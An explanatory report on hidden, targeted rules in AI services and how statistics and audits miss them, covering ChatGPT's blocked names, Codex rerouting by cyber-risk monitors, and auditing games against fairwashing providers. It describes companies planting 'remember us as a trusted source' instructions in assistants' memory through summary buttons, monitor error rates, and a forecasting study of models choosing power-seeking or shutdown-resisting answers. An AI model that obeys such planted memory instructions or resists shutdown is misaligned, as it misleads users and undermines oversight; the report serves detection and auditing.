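In late November 2024, people discovered that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, stopped when it reached the name and displayed an error message, which suggests a filter on the model's output. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it.

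Users searched for other blocked names and found several, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Some of them were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made up damaging stories about them. It had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, had gone to prison for bribery, and he had threatened to sue. Turley, a law professor, had complained about an invented accusation of sexual harassment. Blocking a name was a crude way to protect someone from such falsehoods, and it also made ChatGPT useless for questions about anyone else with the same name.

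Hood's case shows that a rule applied to every user may still not be discovered quickly. The technology site Ars Technica wrote in December 2024 that it had first run into the block on his name in mid-2023. The rule applied to everyone for well over a year, but few people ask a chatbot about the mayor of an Australian shire, and those who did had little reason to suspect a list of blocked names. The list became news only when users ran into the block on David Mayer, an ordinary name.

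### Accounts flagged as a cyber risk

OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users in February 2026 is harder to judge, because the company announced the policy in advance and had a serious reason for it. When automated monitors flagged a user's activity as a possible hacking risk, a user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable coding model, could get answers from GPT-5.2 instead.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of the company's test thresholds for hacking ability. It completed 80 percent of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 47 percent for the thinking version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026), but it couldn't rule this out and chose to be cautious.

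AI companies have good reasons to treat accounts differently. The wording of a request often does not reveal whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone preparing to break into it. An account's history provides some evidence about which it is. Sending doubtful cases to a weaker model also harms innocent users less than refusing to answer, and security professionals could verify their identity to get the stronger model back.

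The monitor, however, made many mistakes. A fast classifier first picked out conversations related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judged how risky they were. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8 percent of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1 percent of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8 and 24.1 percent. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous conversations.

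These percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic, which contains many easier cases but also very few dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so even a fairly accurate monitor can affect mostly innocent people.

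In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, an affected subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan wrote that Codex had suddenly become much slower one afternoon and had a "very different feeling". He turned on detailed logging, and the logs from February 12, a week after the launch, listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. He later added that the switch had happened again even though he had verified his identity. Some of the wrong flags at that time reportedly came from a bug that OpenAI then fixed.

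He had to look in the logs because OpenAI had disclosed that rerouting existed but did not notify many of the users it applied to. OpenAI acknowledged in its guide to the safeguards that only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message when it switched models, and said other versions would follow within days. A message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also described notifications for all versions as planned.

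An API customer who exceeded the threshold would instead lose access and receive an error message. A tester using the API would have seen an explicit refusal, while a Codex user got a plausible answer from another model.

An account-level rule also affects requests unrelated to the suspicious activity. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. His guide links to complaints from April 2026 by a developer reorganizing a user interface and by someone entering a machine-learning competition. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but they could affect all of a flagged user's traffic. Testing with a new account would not reveal this, because the rerouting depends on the account's history.

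OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, but it has done so only in part. According to its help page for the later GPT-5.6 models, a high volume of risky requests can still trigger extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Activity in Codex can also affect ChatGPT.

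The user now sees a message while a check runs and can choose whether to retry with a faster, less capable model. The company promises not to switch models silently under this control. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API and the newer GPT-6 Cyber, still allows the company to suspend access for a user or an organization. It adds checks on individual requests for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain.

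False alarms have continued too. In October 2026 some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who was reverse engineering Samsung smart TVs. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was on the way, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026). Users who lose their accounts at least know that something has happened and can appeal.

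### Instructions planted by outsiders

Someone other than the provider can also set a targeted rule. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memory of AI assistants. They hid the instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. A typical instruction was to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If this worked, the change would affect only people who had clicked the button, and only when they later asked about a related subject.

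Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy as well as a request for trust. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools advertised as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

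These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how often a saved instruction changed a recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases previously reported behavior no longer occurred. The report's stories of a ruined business and a misled parent are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells products that search for such links. But the count of 50 comes from links in email, so it would leave out buttons that appeared only on websites.

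A planted memory, like other saved user data, would not appear as a rule in the provider's settings. The affected user has a better chance of finding it, because many assistants let people view and delete saved memories. But someone who clicked a summary button weeks ago may not remember doing so or know there is anything to look for.

### How the rules came to light

The cases differ most in what it took to expose them:

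| Case | Condition | Who set it | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Signs of a laboratory test | Volkswagen engineers and managers | Road measurements, then an admission | About 7 years |
| Greyball | Rider identified as an official | Uber, with its legal team's approval | Four insiders with documents | Up to 3 years |
| Meta Ad Library | Ads found by popular Japanese searches | Meta staff | Internal documents seen by Reuters | Unclear, perhaps a year |
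| Grok, February 2025 | Sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | One employee, according to xAI | Users reading Grok's reasoning | Days after Grok 3's release |
| Grok, May 2025 | A political topic, though it misfired widely | Someone xAI did not name | Public replies on X | Hours |
| Blocked names | A listed name in the answer | OpenAI | Users comparing errors | Over a year for Hood, unknown for the rest |
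| GPT-5.3-Codex | Activity flagged as a cyber risk | OpenAI | Advance announcement, then users' logs | A week for the user on Hacker News |
| Planted memories | User clicked a certain button | Outside companies | Microsoft's search of links in email | Unknown |

The public found both Grok edits quickly, because anyone could reproduce the February behavior by asking the same question and thousands of people could read the replies in May. With Greyball, officials and ordinary riders could not see each other's version of the app, so it took a leak to expose the difference. A second measurement that avoided the triggering condition exposed Volkswagen's rule, and the Codex user had a log that included the model's name.

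The Codex case became public much faster than the other rules aimed at particular people, probably because OpenAI had announced the safeguards and left the model's name in the logs. Without the logged name, the user would have had only an impression that the answers were different. A company that wanted to hide a switch between models could remove the name from the logs or keep the original model's name there.

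Users are also more likely to notice and share behavior that looks strange. They might post a screenshot of an answer that stops in the middle of a name, or of a lecture on South Africa under a post about baseball, but probably not of a recommendation for one accounting program over another. None of the topic rules in the table produced a fluent, relevant answer with a slight bias. The February edit to Grok came closest, and users caught it because the model happened to display the instruction in its reasoning.

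Like the accidental faults, these eight cases cannot show how common such changes are, because the table leaves out undiscovered ones. For the same reason, the times in the last column are probably shorter than is typical. If a company had added a rule to a chatbot when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the rule had stayed hidden for as long as Volkswagen's, the public would not learn of it until late 2029.

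## Why averages and random samples miss small groups

Suppose a provider adds a rule that affects one in a thousand requests to its chatbot. Before the change, 5 percent of the chatbot's answers were bad by some agreed standard, both for those requests and for all others. Afterwards, half of the answers to the affected requests are bad. That is a tenfold increase for the people affected, but the overall rate of bad answers only rises from 5 percent to 5.045 percent.

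If a share p of requests is affected and the rate of bad answers among them rises by d, the overall rate rises by p × d. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.45, the overall rate rises by 0.00045, or 0.045 percentage points. Detecting a change this small takes a very large random sample.

### How many requests a test needs

A tester might compare a sample of answers from before the change with a sample from after it. The rate in each sample varies by chance, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many requests. Since the difference is p × d, the required sample size grows roughly as 1/(p × d)².

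The usual formula for the number of requests per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85. With rates of 0.05 and 0.05045, the bracket comes to 0.0475 + 0.0479 = 0.0954, and the squared difference is 0.0000002025. The answer is about 3.7 million requests per arm.

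Inside the slice, the rates are 0.05 and 0.50. The bracketed term is 0.0475 + 0.25 = 0.2975 and the squared difference between the rates is 0.2025, so n is 11.5, which rounds up to 12 requests per arm.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is fine for millions of requests but rough for 12, when the "before" arm would contain fewer than one bad answer on average. Fisher's exact test uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts instead. With 12 requests per arm, it would detect the change only about 59 percent of the time. Raising that above 80 percent takes 17 requests per arm, which is still a tiny test.

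As a middle option, a tester who can identify the slice's requests afterwards could sample about 12,000 requests per arm at random and keep only the dozen or so that belong to the slice. In this example, random sampling therefore multiplies the number of requests needed by about 1,000, and averaging over the whole sample multiplies it by about another 300. To avoid either increase, a tester has to know or guess what defines the slice.

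### The chance of reaching the slice

If a slice makes up a share p of all requests, a set of n random requests includes at least one from the slice with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the slice in the example, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 63 percent chance of including one, and it takes 2,995 requests to reach 95 percent. Dividing 3 by p, a shortcut called the *rule of three*, gives nearly the same number. The rule also works in reverse, so a tester who sees no instance of a problem in 3,000 random requests can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000.

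The two requirements grow at very different speeds as the slice shrinks. If bad answers in the slice always rise from 5 to 50 percent, the numbers are:

| Share of requests affected | Overall rate after the change | Requests per arm to detect the rise | Random requests for a 95% chance of reaching the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | About 520 | 29 |
| 1% | 5.45% | About 38,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.045% | About 3.7 million | 2,995 |
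| 0.01% | 5.0045% | About 370 million | 29,956 |

A random sample is much more likely to include requests from the slice than to reveal that anything is wrong there. In the example, 3,000 random requests would produce about 150 bad answers from outside the slice and one or two from inside it, with nothing to distinguish those one or two from the rest. A single bad answer from the slice would be enough to start an investigation if it looked like nothing else, as when ChatGPT stopped with an error at the name "David Mayer". About 6,000 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one such answer.

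All of this assumes that a test request is as likely to fall in the slice as a real user's request. If the condition is an account attribute that the test requests lack, p is zero for those requests, and the formula gives zero for any n. A tester could send ten million benchmark questions through the API without triggering a rule for free accounts in one country. A test run in May would also miss a rule that applies only in June.

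Test accounts can reveal a targeted rule only if at least one of them has the attribute it targets. If a rule applied to 0.1 percent of accounts, a random set of 11 (the number Wang and colleagues used) would have about a 1 percent chance of including an affected account. Asking more questions from each account would not change that chance.

### Many requests from the same few users

The formulas above also treat requests as independent. In practice, one user sends many requests, and a rule attached to an account affects all of them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

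D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's requests are on the quantity of interest. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than requests from different users, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of requests by D gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative.

Suppose a tester samples 3,000 requests, 20 from each of 150 users, and the rule covers 0.1 percent of users. Either all of a user's requests are in the slice or none are, so ρ is 1 and D is 20. The sample therefore has the same chance of including an affected user as 150 independent requests would, which is 14 percent. With 3,000 independent requests, the chance would be 95 percent.

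For the overall rate of bad answers, ρ is lower, but it is probably above zero because some people ask harder questions than others. With a ρ of 0.05 and 20 requests per user, D is 1.95, so the test needs 7.2 million requests per arm instead of 3.7 million. A tester who ignores the clustering will also get too many false alarms, since an unusually bad week for a few heavy users can look like a change in the model. The sticky routing in Anthropic's 2025 incident produced this kind of clustering.

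### What an A/B test averages away

An A/B test estimates the *average treatment effect*, which is the new version's mean effect across everyone eligible. This is the average of the effects in each group, weighted by the group's share of users, so very different sets of group effects can give the same result. If a new version lowers the rate of bad answers by 2 percentage points for half of the users and raises it by 2 points for the other half, the average effect is zero.

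Harm to a smaller group is even easier to cancel out. Suppose the new version does the damage described above to 0.1 percent of users and lowers the rate of bad answers for everyone else by 0.045 percentage points. That improvement, about one answer in 2,200, is enough to bring the average effect to zero. Providers usually release a new version because they expect it to be better, so a general improvement will often be large enough to hide the damage. If the rate fell by half a percentage point for everyone else, the A/B test would show an overall drop of about 0.45 points, and the team would reasonably call the release a success.

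A larger A/B test measures the average more precisely, but the average can still hide harm to a small group. To find that harm, the team has to measure results for separate groups and allow for the false alarms that come with many comparisons.

The data for testing the slice may already exist. A service with 10 million requests a day might give a new version to 2 percent of traffic, the first step Statsig recommends for a staged rollout. The new version would then answer 200,000 requests on the first day, about 200 of them in the slice. Those 200 are far more than enough to test the slice, but 200,000 is only about a twentieth of the number needed to detect the change in the overall average.

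### Looking for a few odd results

A tester who doesn't know which group to examine can still do better than averaging by testing many groups separately and checking whether the results contain more extreme values than chance would produce. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a method for this from an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught in 1976. They wanted to determine whether a large set of normally distributed measurements all have a mean of zero or a small fraction do not.

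Each group first gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. The tester sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. If nothing has changed, about 1 percent of them should be below 0.01, about 2 percent below 0.02, and so on. For the i-th smallest value, p₍ᵢ₎, the tester calculates

√N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

which measures how far the number of small p-values exceeds what chance predicts. The *higher criticism* statistic is the largest of these figures over the smaller p-values. The tester doesn't have to choose a cutoff in advance, because the method tries all of them.

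For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 topics have changed, each by three standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a result). The average over all topics moves by 0.03 standard errors, which is hard to distinguish from its own chance variation of 0.032. But chance alone would put only about 1.35 topics above three standard errors, and the expected number here is about 6.3. That excess is more than four times the usual chance variation in the number of such topics.

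Whether any such test can detect the changes depends on how many groups have changed and by how much. If a fraction N^(−β) of N groups has changed, with β between ½ and 1, the change in each affected group must be larger than √(2r × log N) standard errors to be detectable, where r is β − ½ for β up to ¾ and (1 − √(1 − β))² above that. The limit is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 changed topics in 1,000, and about 3.7 for a single changed topic. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theory describes what happens as N becomes very large.

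*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) explains that higher criticism works everywhere above the limit even when the fraction and the size of the change are unknown, as they normally would be to an auditor. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) adds that the method also reaches the limit in many problems where the measurements are not normally distributed. It is less clear whether the method can be adapted to results that consist of several measurements, such as an answer's length, tone and accuracy.

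The method also depends on accurate p-values. If the tester underestimates how much topics normally vary from week to week, unchanged topics will too often get very small p-values. A significant result indicates only that some groups have changed, and the tester must then find out which. The method also can't detect a change in a group it never sampled.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to individual answers to catch API providers who secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The method scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for legitimate settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above normal. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate the scores, so outsiders cannot use this method to audit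 closed models such as GPT or Claude.

Detection depended heavily on the share of requests that the substitute model answered. On short answers, with 200 requests, the method detected an older version of the Qwen model 73 percent of the time when it answered a quarter of requests, 33 percent when it answered a tenth, and 9 percent when it answered a twentieth. A DeepSeek model was easier to recognize, and the method detected it 76 percent of the time even when it answered a twentieth of requests. Another deployment of the older Qwen model was almost undetectable on longer answers, even when it answered a quarter of requests. The false alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on 26 services that made no substitutions.

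None of these rates comes close to one in 1,000. The method needed at least six to nine odd answers among 200 to raise an alarm, depending on the model and the type of request. A group making up 0.1 percent of the answers would contribute an average of 0.2 answers to a sample of that size.

### What usage statistics leave out

A large provider handles millions of requests a day, so it could in principle collect 3.7 million answers from before a change and another 3.7 million from after it. But grading them all would be costly, and the overall rate of bad answers would also move for other reasons. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use made up about 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. If bad answers were 0.3 percentage points more common in personal conversations than in others, the weekend alone would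 raise the overall rate by about 0.045 points, as much as the hidden change in the example.

Conversation topics also vary by season. Conversations about taxes were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A provider can correct for known patterns like these, but it would have to do so extremely well to detect a shift of 0.045 points.

The problem is worse with user feedback, because most people who get a bad answer don't report it. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and users press the thumbs-down button on one bad answer in 100. It would receive about 500 complaints a day before the change and 504.5 after it, but the daily count would vary by about 22 by chance. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 390 days of complaints before the change and another 390 after it, even if nothing else changed in that time.

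Tools that group conversations by subject could in theory do better, but they omit small groups to protect privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name that Anthropic uses. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. Another model then names and describes each cluster for analysts. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts, and a last check removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information.

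The paper does not give the minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one the system would remove. Tamkin and colleagues also withheld the exact number of clusters, because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. They say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, since it only identifies patterns that run through many conversations.

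Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups used it, each on about 250,000 conversations. The report's appendix (2026) confirms that the minimums still apply to clusters and overlaps between them, but again gives no figures. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies. It had asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

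The *Data Documentation* (2026) for Anthropic's January 2026 public data release sets minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. Anthropic uses the label "not_classified" both for conversations it filtered out for privacy and for those it could not classify, so a reader can't tell the two apart.

Whether these tools could show the slice in the example depends on what defines it. A topic with 0.1 percent of requests would have about 250 conversations in a study of 250,000, enough to pass a minimum of 50. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites a topic of about this size in Anthropic's data, agricultural business, research and technology, with 0.15 percent of requests. But if the rule applied only in a country with 2 percent of users, only about five of the 250 conversations would be in the slice, and the tool would suppress them.

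Even a visible cluster shows only what people asked about, which may not change when the answers get worse, so an analyst would have to ask about the answers too. Researchers using Anthropic Insights can do this by writing their own questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user. METR, one of the three outside groups, also sampled conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model. The same design could reveal a sharp decline within one topic if Claude recognized the bad answers, but researchers would find that hard to check because they can't read the conversations.

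When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it removes the minimum group sizes and lets a small number of authorized employees trace results to individual accounts. These employees could examine a small slice of usage if they had a reason to, but the published examples concern misconduct by users, such as spam and the resale of access. The studies by outside researchers excluded business and API customers, so a rule aimed at those customers would not appear in the results.

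### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of giving one in a test of 1,000 requests, but it will almost certainly give at least one in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method that providers could use to predict such failures from a test too small to contain any.

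Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A request that produced a safe answer in the test might still have a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers call this chance the *elicitation probability*, p, and measure it for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by directly calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of the risk often comes from the few highest values.

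The researchers then predict how high those probabilities will go in a larger set of requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 requests to estimate the probability for the riskiest request in 100,000.

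In the main experiment, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

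The method also worked fairly well without hostile users. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and predicted how likely it would be to choose an answer that sought power or resisted shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points. A provider could use this approach to look for differences that a model produces by itself in response to unusual instructions or user details, if the test includes a fair sample of those instructions and details.

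However, the forecasts assume that test requests and future requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it is false. A targeted rule makes it false if no test request has the account, country or date that triggers the rule. The elicitation probabilities in the test would then be accurate for requests that don't trigger the rule but would contain no information about those that do.

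A rule can also make the results depart from the straight line when the test does reach the slice. The method extends a gradual trend, but a rule can make the probability jump from 5 to 50 percent as soon as its condition is met. A random test of 1,000 requests would include about one from the example slice, which would be one outlier among the ten points that determine the line. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta release to make them more realistic. They acknowledge that a beta test can't account for changes over time, so it would miss a rule that takes effect a month later.

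## What auditing theory says when the provider can recognize the auditor

Sample-size calculations assume that a provider answers testers the same way it answers everyone else. Volkswagen and Uber violated that assumption with software that recognized inspectors. An auditor whom the provider recognizes could send ten million requests and measure very precisely how the provider treats auditors, but not how it treats everyone else.

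Computer scientists have analyzed this problem as a game between an auditor and a provider. Most of their results concern systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and audits that test whether the system treats two groups of people equally.

### The rules of the game

The provider runs a *production system*, which makes decisions about real users. The auditor sends the provider a list of test questions, gets a yes or no for each, and calculates a score. One common score is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between the shares of two groups that get a yes. If a system approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women, the gap is 12 points. The provider passes if the gap is within a limit set by the auditor, say 5 points.

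The provider knows how the auditor will calculate the score and sees the questions before answering. It can send the production system's real answers or different ones. *Fairwashing* means giving an auditor answers that look fair while leaving the production system unchanged. The auditor therefore must check whether the answers pass and whether users get the same ones.

### Why one source is not enough

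In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who can only use an interface that the provider runs for audits cannot detect any manipulation that meets the test's threshold.

In the proof, the provider first works out the score that its real answers would get, and sends them if they pass. If they fail, it looks for another set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, every provider would fail on those questions and the audit would be pointless. Otherwise, the provider sends the passing set. The auditor then has answers that an honest and fair provider could have sent, so nothing in them can reveal the manipulation. A longer list of questions doesn't help, because the provider can do the same with any list.

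*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports the same limit in an experiment with 1,500 small classifiers. For each test question, a simulated provider reported either the model's real answer or its answer to a similar case with the opposite result. Detectors given only the question and the reported yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, regardless of their size or the number of questions. They improved when they were also given the model's raw score and internal calculations, but still averaged only about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

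### Comparing two sources

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose giving the auditor a second source that the provider does not control, such as the answers that ordinary users see. The auditor sends questions to the audit interface, collects some corresponding observations from the second source, and counts the mismatches. The auditor tests for fairness and for mismatches separately, so a regulator can treat discrimination and deception as different offenses.

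The two sources rarely match perfectly even when the provider is honest. For example, a hiring system's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public page only accepts a résumé. The auditor could guess gender from first names. A simple rule based on the last letter was right for 94.2 percent of the French names the researchers used. The auditor should therefore expect about 5.8 percent of comparisons to disagree because of wrong guesses, and raise an alarm only when the share is well above that.

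The test of this design used census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive result 24 percent as often as men, below the 80 percent the audit required. The simulated provider could pass by changing 32 percent of the women's negative results to positive on the audit interface. With a budget of 750 queries, 127 of them used for cross-checks, the auditor detected this manipulation 70 percent of the time.

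That figure is lower than the paper's formula suggests. An honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and the auditor would raise an alarm above about 12. If 32 percent of the cross-checked answers were false, there would be about 43 mismatches, and the auditor would almost always raise an alarm. The difference may arise because the provider changed only some of the answers about women, so many cross-checks covered unchanged answers.

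About 340 cross-checks raised detection to 100 percent. But the margin of error on the fairness score was then 57 percent, far too wide to judge whether a provider meets an 80 percent threshold. An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring the disparity well and checking that the answers are real.

The design fails if the auditor estimates the expected mismatch rate from data the provider supplies. Suppose the provider persuades the auditor that the two sources normally disagree 34 percent of the time instead of 5.8 percent. The auditor would then expect 43 mismatches in 127 checks from an honest provider, and the manipulation would look like ordinary noise. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider can always choose a false rate that hides its manipulation, no matter how many cross-checks the auditor makes. They recommend estimating the rate from outside sources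 such as a national census.

The second source also has to show what real users get. Greyball would have defeated an official who used Uber's ordinary app as the second source. Auditors can make themselves harder to identify by changing IP addresses and imitating ordinary behavior, but they can't be sure it worked.

### Check queries and hidden questions

A provider can often hide a disparity between groups by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues give the example of an audit with 400 questions, 200 about each of two groups. Changing one answer moves the rate for that question's group by half a percentage point, so two changes are enough to hide a one-point disparity. The minimum number of changes is the disparity multiplied by the number of questions about the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 questions were about the smaller group, four changes could hide a ten-point disparity.

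Check queries can catch some of these changes, because the auditor already knows the production answer to each one. The probability that at least one of them exposes the manipulation is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider changes, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that a check query looks like any other question to the provider. Each check query has a q × m/n chance of catching a changed answer, and the formula gives the chance that they don't all miss.

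With 400 questions, 20 check queries and a q of 1, an auditor would catch a provider that changed two answers about 10 percent of the time. If the provider changed 80 answers, the figure would be about 99 percent. The table gives more examples for an audit with equal groups and check queries that the provider never recognizes:

| Answers changed | Disparity hidden | 5 check queries | 20 check queries | 50 check queries |
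|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 10 points | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 80 | 40 points | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Check queries therefore usually catch a provider that changes many answers but often miss one that changes only a few. To have a 95 percent chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need to already know the production answers to 311 of the 400 questions. The chance of detection also depends on q. If the provider recognizes half of the check queries and answers those honestly, the chance of catching 80 changes with 20 checks falls to 88 percent, and it falls to zero if the provider recognizes them all.

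Godinot and colleagues designed an *oblivious audit*, in which the provider never learns which answers the auditor reads. First, the two sides agree on a large set of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the results, which stops it from changing them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and reads only those answers through *private information retrieval*. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the provider's computer combines it with the whole database and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Each retrieval took less than four seconds, even with an 8-gigabyte database.

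This would stop a provider from cleaning up only the answers it expects the auditor to see, as Meta did with its Ad Library. The provider would have to change answers throughout the larger set, and it would have to change a larger share of them because a random sample might happen to look less fair than the whole set.

In the team's calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the provider. For a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, an auditor using 20 check queries caught a provider hiding racial disparity 60.1 percent of the time, up from 36.5 percent in an ordinary audit. But much of this improvement comes from the setup. The provider was trying to hide half of its disparity, but in all seven cases it needed such a large safety margin against an unlucky sample that it had to remove the whole disparity, which takes twice as many changes. The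 difference would be smaller if the provider had a looser limit or the auditor had a larger sample.

The protocol worked poorly for small groups. In a set of social media posts where the smallest language group made up 8 percent of the questions, 50 check queries caught the provider only 2.8 percent of the time. The disparity in that case was also less than one point, so the provider had little to hide. A narrowly targeted change could be even harder to catch. If a provider changed one answer in 1,000, then 20 check queries would expose it about 2 percent of the time.

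Hiding the questions also doesn't prove that the answers came from the production system. The provider could answer the whole set with a fairer model that users never reach. Only the check queries connect the audit to what users get, so an oblivious audit still needs a second source.

### What the auditor should keep secret

An auditor who has no access to production answers may still know what reasonable answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who knows the correct answers to a set of cases. If the provider's answers contain more errors than a competent model should make, the auditor concludes that the provider has manipulated them.

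This kind of audit works only if the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor expects. A provider that knows can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to look honest. A public benchmark therefore gives an auditor little protection, because the provider can look up the expected answers.

Even when the audit data was private, providers could hide disparities of 10 to 20 points in experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples reduced the amount a provider could hide to zero when the task was to recognize a smile, but not in the other three cases plotted. Recognizing a smile is easy, so competent models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. On harder tasks, honest models differ more, and a manipulated one can pass as a slightly less accurate model.

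The method also fails if the correct answers are perfectly fair. A provider that manipulates its answers to make them fairer then brings them closer to what the auditor expects, and so looks more honest.

The timing of audits needs the same secrecy. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds. When the company knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and added 5 percentage points in all the others, so the auditor never saw a discrepancy. This stopped working when the auditor picked the rounds at random and kept them private. If the auditor checks four of the 12 rounds, and the company misreports in three, there is about a 75 percent chance that the auditor checks at least one of those three. Publishing the random schedule in advance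 would remove this advantage, because the company could plan around it.

### Some models leave more room to cheat

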